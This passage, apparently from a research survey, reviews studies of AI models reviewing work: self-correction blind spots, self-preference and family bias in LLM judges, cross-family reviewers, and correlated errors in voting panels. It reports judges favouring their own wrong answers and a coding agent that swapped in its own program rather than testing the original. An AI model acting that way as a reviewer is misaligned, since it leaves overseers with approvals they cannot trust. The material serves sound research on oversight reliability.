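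Models trained to reason at length do better at correcting themselves as they go. Their blind spot on *Self-Correction Bench* was small or negative. DeepSeek-R1, one such model, identified the incorrect claim every time in the test by Chen and colleagues, including when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning. Training on corrections may therefore help a model notice a faulty step without making it a stricter judge of its finished work.

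More reasoning can also lead back to the same mistake. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) asked models for an immediate answer, then had them solve the same question with full reasoning. The reasoning often ended in the original wrong answer. In a related test on MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, Qwen3-8B chose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and its final one when the two differed. It chose the final answer 97.7% of the time and was wrong whenever only the earlier answer was right.

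### Reviewing whole documents in a fresh session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to test how many more errors a reviewer finds in a new conversation. The test covered 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

| Review | Planted errors found | Comments that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27% | 32% |
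| Fresh session, work and original request | 22% | 27% |
| Author's session, first review | 28% | 26% |
| Author's session, second review | 23% | 21% |

On a score that combines the two columns, the fresh session given only the work did significantly better than a second review in the author's session, but not significantly better than a single review there. The fresh session still missed nearly three quarters of the errors.

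The evidence has several weaknesses. The reviews in the author's session were in Korean, while those in fresh sessions were in English. Song also excluded one run because its records appeared to come from a script and could not be confirmed as the model's output. With that run included, the fresh session would have beaten all three alternatives. The errors were deliberately inserted rather than made by the model while writing. If the bias is strongest for work that a model has just produced, this test may understate the benefit of a fresh session.

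### What a fresh context leaves in place

A fresh context removes the model's visible commitment to its earlier turns but adds no knowledge. In the earlier formula for repeated review, it can raise s, the chance of catching an error outside the blind spot, but it cannot reduce u, the share of errors inside it. If u is 0.4 and commitment halves s from 0.7 to 0.35, the detection rate falls from 42% to 21%, and a fresh context restores it to 42%. The other 58% of errors still pass, most of them because the reviewer and the author lack the same knowledge.

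Reviewers can also keep a low threshold for approval when they work outside the author's conversation. All ten reviewers on BOBA-Bench worked in fresh contexts, and seven of them approved at least 77% of the wrong code.

Opinions in the new prompt can also sway the verdict. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a false claim labelled as memory only 3% of the time by default. Adding one sentence that told it to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate to 70%. Kumaran and colleagues found that hiding a model's first answer made it more responsive to contrary advice, and that it lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. A new conversation that opens with the author's assurance that the work is correct may therefore replace one source of false approval with another.

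Moving the review to a new conversation takes a little more computation, because the model must process the work again, while a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse earlier computation. The new conversation also lacks any specification, source document or test result that appeared only in the old one. The reviewer needs that material, but it can do without the author's reasoning and assessment of the work.

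## Experiments with reviewers from another model family

A reviewer from another model family may differ from the author model in its knowledge and in which text is familiar to it, whereas starting a fresh conversation with the author model changes neither. Research on this question grew out of the narrower observation that models comparing several answers tended to choose their own.

### Early evidence of self-preference

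In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by another model or a person, without being told who had written which. For every pair of models, their average preferences for their own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%, so at least one model must have overrated its own summaries.

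GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% accuracy after fine-tuning on 500 articles, and the models that recognised their own summaries more reliably also preferred them more strongly. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers took this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference. Swapping the order of the two summaries also made GPT-4 reverse its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 89% of the time.

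In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared the choices of AI judges with those of people who had chosen between two models' answers in a conversation. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

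However, that measure mixes bias with poor judgement. Across all these comparisons, GPT-4 chose its own answer 90% of the time and people chose it 88% of the time, so GPT-4 hardly overrated itself. A judge that picked GPT-4's answer at random 90% of the time would have a bias score of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

Their other result matters more for the choice of reviewer. Most of the open models favoured answers with low perplexity, meaning text that the judge finds predictable, and several did so more strongly than people did. For most of these models, the preference was about as strong when another model had written the text. This fits the familiarity explanation, which predicts that judges will also favour text from related models. Recognising its own output may still strengthen a judge's preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the preference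 ratio (where 1 means no preference) reached 1.88 on a coding benchmark for outputs that the judges identified as their own.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

A capable model may prefer its own answers because they are better or because they are its own. To separate the two cases, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used competition mathematics, exam questions and short programs, all with known answers. Eleven open models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The main measures used only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

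Models that solved more of the tasks were also better judges, and when they preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time. But when only the other model's answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model's own answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose a model's own answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs, and the model always chooses it. In the other five pairs its own answer is wrong, but it still chooses that answer four times. Then 95 of its 99 choices in its own favour (96%) are correct, although it chose its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer was wrong.

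The same arithmetic may explain why two studies seem to disagree about model size. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that larger models have less self-preference, but it measures the average gap between a model's scores for its own answers and a set of reference judgments. The strong model in the example gains only four undeserved wins per 100 comparisons, while a weaker model that is wrong in 50 pairs and favours itself in 40% of them gains 20.

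Even when a model prefers its own wrong answer, authorship may have little to do with it, because models tend to judge anyone's answers poorly on questions they cannot answer themselves. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is then the difference between how often the judge chooses its own wrong answer and how often it chooses the substitute.

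| Judge and task | Chose its own inferior answer | Difference from the substitute (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

On average, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared. In the last row, which repeats Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own. Some self-preference remained in several larger models, especially on exam questions. The control also provides little evidence about family preference, because if the substitute came from a model related to the judge, a family preference would raise both rates and cancel out.

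Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the substitute as a baseline, found only inconsistent benefits from such reasoning, and Qwen models sometimes became more biased. Some of the improvement Chen and colleagues found may therefore have come from better judgement of hard questions in general.

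These results weaken the case for replacing a reviewer merely because it wrote the work. If a reviewer accepts wrong answers to hard questions no matter who wrote them, a better reviewer would need more ability or different knowledge, and choosing a model from another developer doesn't guarantee either.

### Favour for relatives

Self-preference could extend to a whole family. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, looked for this in nine judges from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. The judges rated 5,364 answers and summaries on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and three trained people rated each one as well. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

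judge's score = judge's baseline + β × human score + self-bias + family bias + error

The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own work, the family term applies only to work by other models in its family, and β measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings. The baseline captures the judge's general strictness or leniency, so a judge that gives everything high scores gets a high baseline, not a high family bias.

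GPT and Claude judges gave models from their own families higher scores than the human ratings justified. Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B judged its own work more harshly than other models' work. The results barely changed when the researchers adjusted for length or replaced the human ratings with ratings from judges in other families.

The effects were small. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and the self-bias was comparable to the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A bias of this size is enough to change the ranking of two close models, but it would change an approval only for work near the cutoff. Because most of the rated answers were good, the experiment also does not show how often family bias leads a reviewer to approve an error.

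### What another family adds to verification

Lu and colleagues measured how often reviewers approved errors. They tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to specialist science questions. Each reviewer judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models outside it.

Their main measure, verifier gain, also estimates how much accuracy would rise if the author kept producing answers until the reviewer approved one. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of correct answers, but the one from the author's model family approves 80% of wrong answers and the one from another family approves 50%.

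| Reviewer | Author's accuracy | Correct answers approved, per 100 | Wrong answers approved, per 100 | Accuracy of approved answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 60% | 54 | 32 | 62.8% | 2.8 points |
| Outsider | 60% | 54 | 20 | 73.0% | 13.0 points |
| Outsider | 90% | 81 | 5 | 94.2% | 4.2 points |

As the last row shows, the same outsider adds much less when the author is usually right. In terms of Youden's J,

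gain = b·(1 − b)·J / p

where b is the author's accuracy and p is the share of answers that the reviewer approves. For the outsider in the second row, this gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.74 = 0.13.

Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the reviewer came from another model family, smaller gains when it came from the same family, and the smallest when models reviewed their own answers. The pattern was clearest for the strongest reasoning models in the study, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, which gained almost nothing from self-review. As models became better at solving the tasks, they approved more of the wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

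One likely reason is that strong models already check their work while they solve a problem. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. As on BOBA-Bench, the author model has usually checked its work once already and missed the errors that remain.

Training may also lead models from the same family to the same wrong solutions. Compared with their base models, Qwen models with reasoning training approved more of their own wrong answers but were better at reviewing other families' work. In a separate analysis of 108 cross-family pairs, reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions to the same problems resembled the author's. A model from the author's family that solves problems differently could therefore be a better reviewer than one from another family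 that solves them in much the same way.

Part of the cross-family advantage may arise simply because the reviewed authors differ in ability. When a strong model reviews its own work, there are few errors to find, and those few are hard to spot. Many of the authors in other families are weaker, so their work has more room for improvement and its errors are easier to catch. The averages for the three kinds of review therefore reflect differences between authors as well as the relationship between reviewer and author.

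The families in the study are also not fully separate. The study counts base models as families of their own, and DeepSeek built its models of this size on Qwen and Llama models. These relationships probably make the measured difference between families smaller than it would be for unrelated models. The study's figures may not hold for the proprietary models that developers commonly use for review, since it includes none of them and tests no model with more than 72 billion parameters.

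Gains were also larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on factual recall. A reviewer can check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules even if it could not have solved the puzzle, but it generally has to know a fact to check it.

### Shared mistakes across families

To test whether models from different families have different gaps in their knowledge, researchers can give many models the same questions and compare their wrong answers, without running any reviews.

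Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first had to allow for agreement by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. A standard correction is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

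If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The researchers' own measure, CAPA, also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong option and how much probability they give each option.

They then had nine models judge other models' written answers without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. It also held for models outside the judge's family. The study can't show that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to the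 judge without also changing its ability.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On a leaderboard where each question had three wrong options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because question writers usually make some wrong options more tempting than others.

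Sharing a developer explained only a little of the agreement between models. On the first leaderboard, it raised agreement between wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more than two average models, regardless of developer. On the other leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6.

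Models from different developers can also be very similar. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

### Whether errors have grown more alike

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure.

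Both studies compare stronger and weaker models on leaderboards from around the start of 2025. They do not follow successive generations, and their data include no models from late 2026. If the pattern has continued, two current models from rival developers share more of their remaining errors than two weak models did, and using a reviewer from another family reduces the blind spot less than it once would have.

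Faulty answer keys could account for some of the trend in shared errors. When the key is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right answer, which is then scored as a shared error. Such questions make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve. The trend is therefore most convincing on questions whose answers someone has rechecked.

### More detection without better answers

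Finding an error in review is useful only if someone then fixes it. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) followed 100 olympiad mathematics problems through solution, review and revision. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, solved each problem once. A reviewer then approved or rejected each solution, and after a rejection Flash-Lite received the critique and could revise its answer. Every reviewer saw the same 100 solutions, of which 48 were wrong.

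| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | J | Answers repaired | Answers damaged | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (the author) | 85% | 35% | 0.51 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 56% | 2% | 0.54 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 4% | 0% | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Self-review detected the most errors but did not significantly improve the final answers. The author model was a strict judge of its own work, unlike the lenient self-reviewers in most other studies. It rejected 41 wrong answers and 18 correct ones. When revising, it corrected only nine of the 41 wrong answers. It left 15 of the 18 correct answers unchanged and replaced the other three with wrong ones.

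With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, accuracy was 12 points higher than with no review, a significant improvement (p = 0.0005). Its advantage over self-review was not significant (p = 0.238), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 24% of the time if the two reviewers were equally useful. Tanveer calls gpt-oss-20b the cheaper option, although its reviews used more tokens per problem. Both reviewers used about the same number of tokens for each additional correct answer.

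The two reviewers may differ in more than strictness, even though their values of J are almost equal. Under the earlier bell-curve model, the scores of correct and wrong answers are 1.45 standard deviations apart for self-review and 2.23 for gpt-oss-20b. But the second figure depends heavily on a single false rejection, and with three it would be 1.73. A rate limit also cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as approvals. This can only have lowered its detection rate, but it may have lowered its false rejection rate too.

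The model gpt-oss-20b may have been a better reviewer because it came from another family or because it was better at mathematics. The study does not report how well it solves these problems. Llama-3.1-8B also came from another family, but it could solve almost none of the problems, and its reviews changed no answers.

### Separating family from ability

One way to separate the two is to have each of two models review the work of both. Let D(A, B) be the detection rate when model A reviews model B's wrong work. The average benefit of exchanging reviewers is

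F = ½·[D(A, B) + D(B, A) − D(A, A) − D(B, B)]

If A is the better reviewer, D(A, B) and D(A, A) both rise, and the difference cancels out. If A's errors are harder to find, D(B, A) and D(A, A) both fall, which also cancels out. The cancellation is exact only if the effects of reviewer skill and error difficulty are additive, but it removes much of what makes other comparisons hard to interpret.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run code, and returned either the original program or a corrected one. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

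| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs by 18 points, but GPT-5.5's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's programs by nine. With pass rates in place of detection rates, F is ½ × (89.7 + 82.8 − 91.4 − 84.5) = −1.7 points. That is a difference of four programs out of 232, so the experiment gives no sign that a reviewer from another family helps on average. Averaged over both authors, final programs passed about seven points more often with Claude as the reviewer than with GPT-5.5. Most of the apparent benefit of Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's programs therefore came from having the stronger programmer do the review.

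The individual repairs support the same conclusion. Ten of Claude's drafts failed the tests, and each reviewer fixed three of them. Of GPT-5.5's 33 failed drafts, Claude fixed 26 and GPT-5.5 fixed 21. Ten drafts are too few to rule out that a reviewer from another family can catch errors Claude misses, but GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working programs. The prompt asked reviewers to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, which may have encouraged them to rewrite working code.

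Because the reviewer returned a finished program, the test measures how well it repairs code more than how well it judges it. A strong reviewer could have ignored the draft and solved the problem from scratch. Claude scored 89.7% when reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, close to the 91.4% it scored alone.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) instead counted the errors that reviewers found. This follow-up to the fresh-session experiment had the same number of works and planted errors, but used three reviewer models from two developers. The best reviewer from the other developer did not score significantly higher than the author model in a fresh session on a measure combining error detection with comment accuracy. A smaller model from that developer did no better than the author model either.

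The two stronger reviewers found partly different errors. Of the errors that at least one of them found, both found only 41%. Together, one review from each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the author model. That difference was significant, but the pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the outside model alone. Song concludes that the experiment does not show whether the improvement came from using different models or from the outside reviewer's ability.

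### Separating family from strictness

Models from one developer may also be stricter than others, no matter whose work they review. On BOBA-Bench, for example, replacing a Claude reviewer with one of the strict OpenAI models would sharply raise the detection rate, even though those models barely distinguish correct code from wrong code. If an experiment reported only detection, this increase would look like a benefit of using a different model family.

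F cancels out strictness that a reviewer applies equally to all authors. It can still reflect a reviewer's tendency to be strict with other families' work and lenient with its own family's, because that tendency raises detection only across families. Calculating the same quantity for false rejections would reveal this tendency. If both quantities rise together, the reviewer is treating other families' work more harshly and may not be judging it any more accurately.

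Strictness also varies among models from the same developer. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared two pairs of models, each from a single developer, on programs with rechecked labels. In one pair, the stronger model rejected 3.8% of correct programs and the weaker one 18.6%. In the other, the rates were 9.4% and 18.4%. These differences within families are as large as many of the differences between families, so a result for one model is weak evidence of how strict others in its family will be.

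Access to tools can change strictness too. In the same study, a coding agent that could run the programs it reviewed caught all 157 wrong ones but also rejected 18.2% of the 143 correct ones. That is close to the 16.8% rejected by a chat model from the same developer without tools, while the six chat models in the study averaged 8.8%. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, the agent replaced the program with its own version and ran only that. A successful run showed that the agent's version worked, which is no evidence that the original was wrong.

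## Panels of several AI reviewers

In a panel, several AI reviewers judge the same work, and their verdicts are combined by a fixed rule, most often a majority vote. If the reviewers miss different errors, the panel should catch more than any one of them. Whether it does depends on how often they make the same mistakes and on the voting rule.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger panel, and the probability approaches 1 as the panel grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a panel of three and 98.0% of the time in a panel of nine.

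If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as in the earlier example of 11 verdicts on one failed attempt. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority voting makes the fewest mistakes when both answers are equally common and all voters are equally accurate. Panels of lenient reviewers that mostly see correct work are far from meeting these conditions.

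Independent voters also disagree often. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet about 61% of votes have at least two advisers on each side. A split vote is therefore not a sign of a bad panel. Constant unanimity may mean the questions are easy or the members make the same mistakes.

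### The effective number of votes

To measure shared mistakes, score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the average correlation between two reviewers' scores. If each score has variance σ², the average of k scores has variance (σ²/k)·(1 + (k − 1)·r). The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

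With r = 0 every vote counts in full, and with r = 1 the whole panel is worth one vote. Nine judges with r = 0.391 give n = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As the panel grows, n approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here, so a panel with this correlation would never be worth three independent votes, however many judges it had.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for accuracy. In its model, a hidden factor makes some items harder for every judge at once. However many judges vote, the majority's error rate cannot fall below

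Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where α is the accuracy of one judge, ρ is the correlation between the judges' hidden scores (usually larger than r) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, the floor is 9%, compared with a 20% error rate for one judge.

The effective number of votes can mislead when reviewers differ in strictness. If one reviewer approves everything and another rejects everything, exactly one is wrong each time. Their errors have a correlation of −1, so the formula gives infinitely many votes, although neither verdict carries any information.

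### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. One hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. Kohli also used RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the correct answers are fixed.

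The independent prediction in the table comes from simulated judges. They have the same error patterns as the real judges, but they err together only as much as the items' difficulty explains.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Independent prediction | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
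| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On the three sentence datasets, the panel fell about 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. The best judge beat the panel everywhere except on MNLI, where the difference was within noise. But finding the best judge requires labelled data. Without it, using the panel would be better than picking a judge at random, since the average judge scored only 67.5% on MNLI.

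All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were right on 290 of those 319 (90.9%). If the judges' errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the unanimous items instead of 9.1%, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

Choosing judges from different model families helped little. Judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Giving more weight to better judges, or estimating each judge's error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted if the judges' errors were independent.

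### From sentence pairs to code review

People often disagree about whether one sentence implies another, which may inflate the correlation between the judges' errors. If every judge picks a defensible minority reading, they are all marked wrong. In 22 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, no label was chosen by at least half the people who labeled the item.

But contested labels explain only part of the result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and on RewardBench it was worth fewer than on the sentence datasets. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from those people had given each item. These panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Because the draws were independent, the shortfall from ten votes came entirely from the items, and it was much smaller than the models' shortfall.

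Kohli warns that correlations between judges may differ in code review. Shu (2026) measured them for that task in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*. Seven judges from seven companies read 3,241 short Python programs written by other models, and Shu used full test suites to determine which programs were correct. Because the judges' votes were correlated, the panel was equivalent to only 2.61 independent votes. Its accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 87.2% for the best single judge, GLM-5-Turbo.

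That comparison favours lenient judges, because 80.4% of the programs were correct. Error rates calculated from Shu's figures give a different picture:

| Reviewer | Wrong programs approved | Correct programs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of seven, majority vote | 42% | 12% | 0.47 |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 56% | 2% | 0.42 |

The panel has the higher J, but GLM-5-Turbo separates correct from wrong programs better under the earlier bell-curve model. A stricter threshold might therefore let GLM-5-Turbo beat the panel on both counts.

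Shu then replaced one randomly chosen vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. The effective number of votes hardly changed, at 2.57, but accuracy rose to 84.3%. The whole gain came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split 4–3, because changing one vote cannot overturn a larger majority. An average over all programs can therefore hide how much new evidence helps when the vote is close. The partial tests alone were 87.6% accurate, but they came from the suite that defined correctness, so they could never reject a correct program.

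### A panel that beat every judge

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful panel. Its judges read 12,726 synthetic product descriptions in four languages and decided whether the text supported a stated attribute, contradicted it or did neither. If a description says a laptop stand has a "silver finish", for example, the colour silver is correct, black is incorrect and a weight of 1.2 kg is unknown.

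Seven models, each from a different family, ran with three prompts each, for a total of 21 configurations. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 votes were equivalent to 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent votes. The majority vote was still right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best configuration and 88.0% for the average one.

The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. This gap is wider than Kohli's partly because there was only one model per family, so the "within-family" pairs were the same model under different prompts. Changing the model helped more than changing the prompt. Three families with one prompt each reached 91.8%, while one family with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

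The researchers set the reference labels in a way that favoured the panel. An expert decided only the 11.1% of cases in which the panel's majority disagreed with the label from the generation process. In the rest, the researchers accepted the label because the panel agreed with it. An audit of 400 accepted cases overturned 12, which suggests that about 2% of all the labels are wrong and that the panel's accuracy is nearer 93%. Correcting the labels would also change the best judge's score, but the panel would keep its lead unless that judge had been right on about three quarters of the mislabelled cases.

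### Why similar correlations gave different results

The effective number of votes describes how errors overlap, but the benefit of voting also depends on how accurate the judges are. In the model from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), each item has its own probability of being judged correctly, drawn from a Beta distribution. The distribution's mean is the judges' average accuracy, and its spread produces the correlation r. The table applies this model to both panels, treating each verdict as either right or wrong.

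| | Kohli, MNLI | Scarinci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.36 |
| Average judge | 67.5% | 88.0% |
| Best judge | 71.8% | 92.1% |
| Majority, calculated | 70.9% | 92.4% |
| Majority, measured | 72.0% | 95.2% |

In the model, voting removes about 10% of the average judge's errors on MNLI and 37% on the product descriptions, although the correlations are almost equal. When judges are usually right, a larger share of their errors falls on items that most of the others get right, so the majority vote corrects them. In both studies the best judge was about four points better than the average one, so the panel had to improve on the average judge by more than that to clearly beat the best. It gained 4.5 points on MNLI and 7.2 on the product descriptions, though the favourable labels account for some of the second gain.

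Combining accurate judges into a panel does not guarantee a gain either. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models the reference answers and had them mark solutions right or wrong. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%.

Panels can do better when their members solve the problem themselves. In Liu's experiments, models from several families each answered a question without seeing the candidate answers, and their most common answer determined which candidate was accepted. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this method picked a correct answer 17 times, compared with 11 for a majority vote among one model's own attempts. Wrong numerical answers tend to differ from one another, which makes it easier for the correct answer to be the most common. A yes-or-no review lacks this advantage because all the reviewers who are wrong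 give the same verdict.

Language models often choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Majority, unanimity and veto

A voting rule sets how many reviewers must reject a work for the panel to reject it. If approval must be unanimous, one rejection is enough. A majority rule requires more than half of the reviewers to reject, and a minority veto requires a number in between.

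Suppose five reviewers each reject 4% of correct work and approve 75% of wrong work. The third column of the table assumes that their mistakes are independent. The last column assumes that half of the wrong works contain errors that none of the five ever catches, and that each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching any other error, so a single reviewer still approves 75% of wrong work. Both columns assume that false rejections are independent.

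| Rejections needed | Correct work rejected | Wrong work approved, independent errors | Wrong work approved, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (unanimous approval) | 18.5% | 24% | 52% |
| Two (minority veto) | 1.5% | 63% | 59% |
| Three (majority) | 0.1% | 90% | 75% |
| Five (unanimous rejection) | almost 0% | 99.9% | 98% |

Majority voting is a poor rule for lenient reviewers. It removes their few false rejections but approves at least as much wrong work as one reviewer would. Requiring unanimous approval reduces false approvals most, but it rejects much correct work, and it loses much of its advantage when the reviewers miss the same errors. Requiring two rejections beats a single reviewer on both error rates in this example. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, a veto by four of 14 reviewers also detected more wrong work than a majority vote did. A veto can be useless with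 strict reviewers. If one rejection is enough, five independent reviewers that each reject 58% of correct work would together reject almost 99% of it.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested every possible panel of one to six reviewers drawn from six open models. A panel approved a database query only if every member approved it. The panels reviewed 492 queries that the same six models had written. The best single reviewers had a J just below 0.4, and the best pairs and trios did slightly better. Panels of four or five approved few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. Results depended on which models were on the panel, and adding a weak reviewer could lower J.

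*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used the majority verdict of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that their disagreements reflected systematic differences in strictness, with Gemini the strictest. If strictness were their only difference, voting would add no new judgement, because the majority would always match the middle judge's verdict and a veto would always match the strictest judge's.

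Changing the number of rejections required therefore trades one kind of error for the other. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found the same with repeated votes from one model, gpt-oss-120b, on competition proofs. With 16 votes per proof and a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correct proofs, the model detected 38% of the wrong ones, and adding more votes eventually stopped helping.

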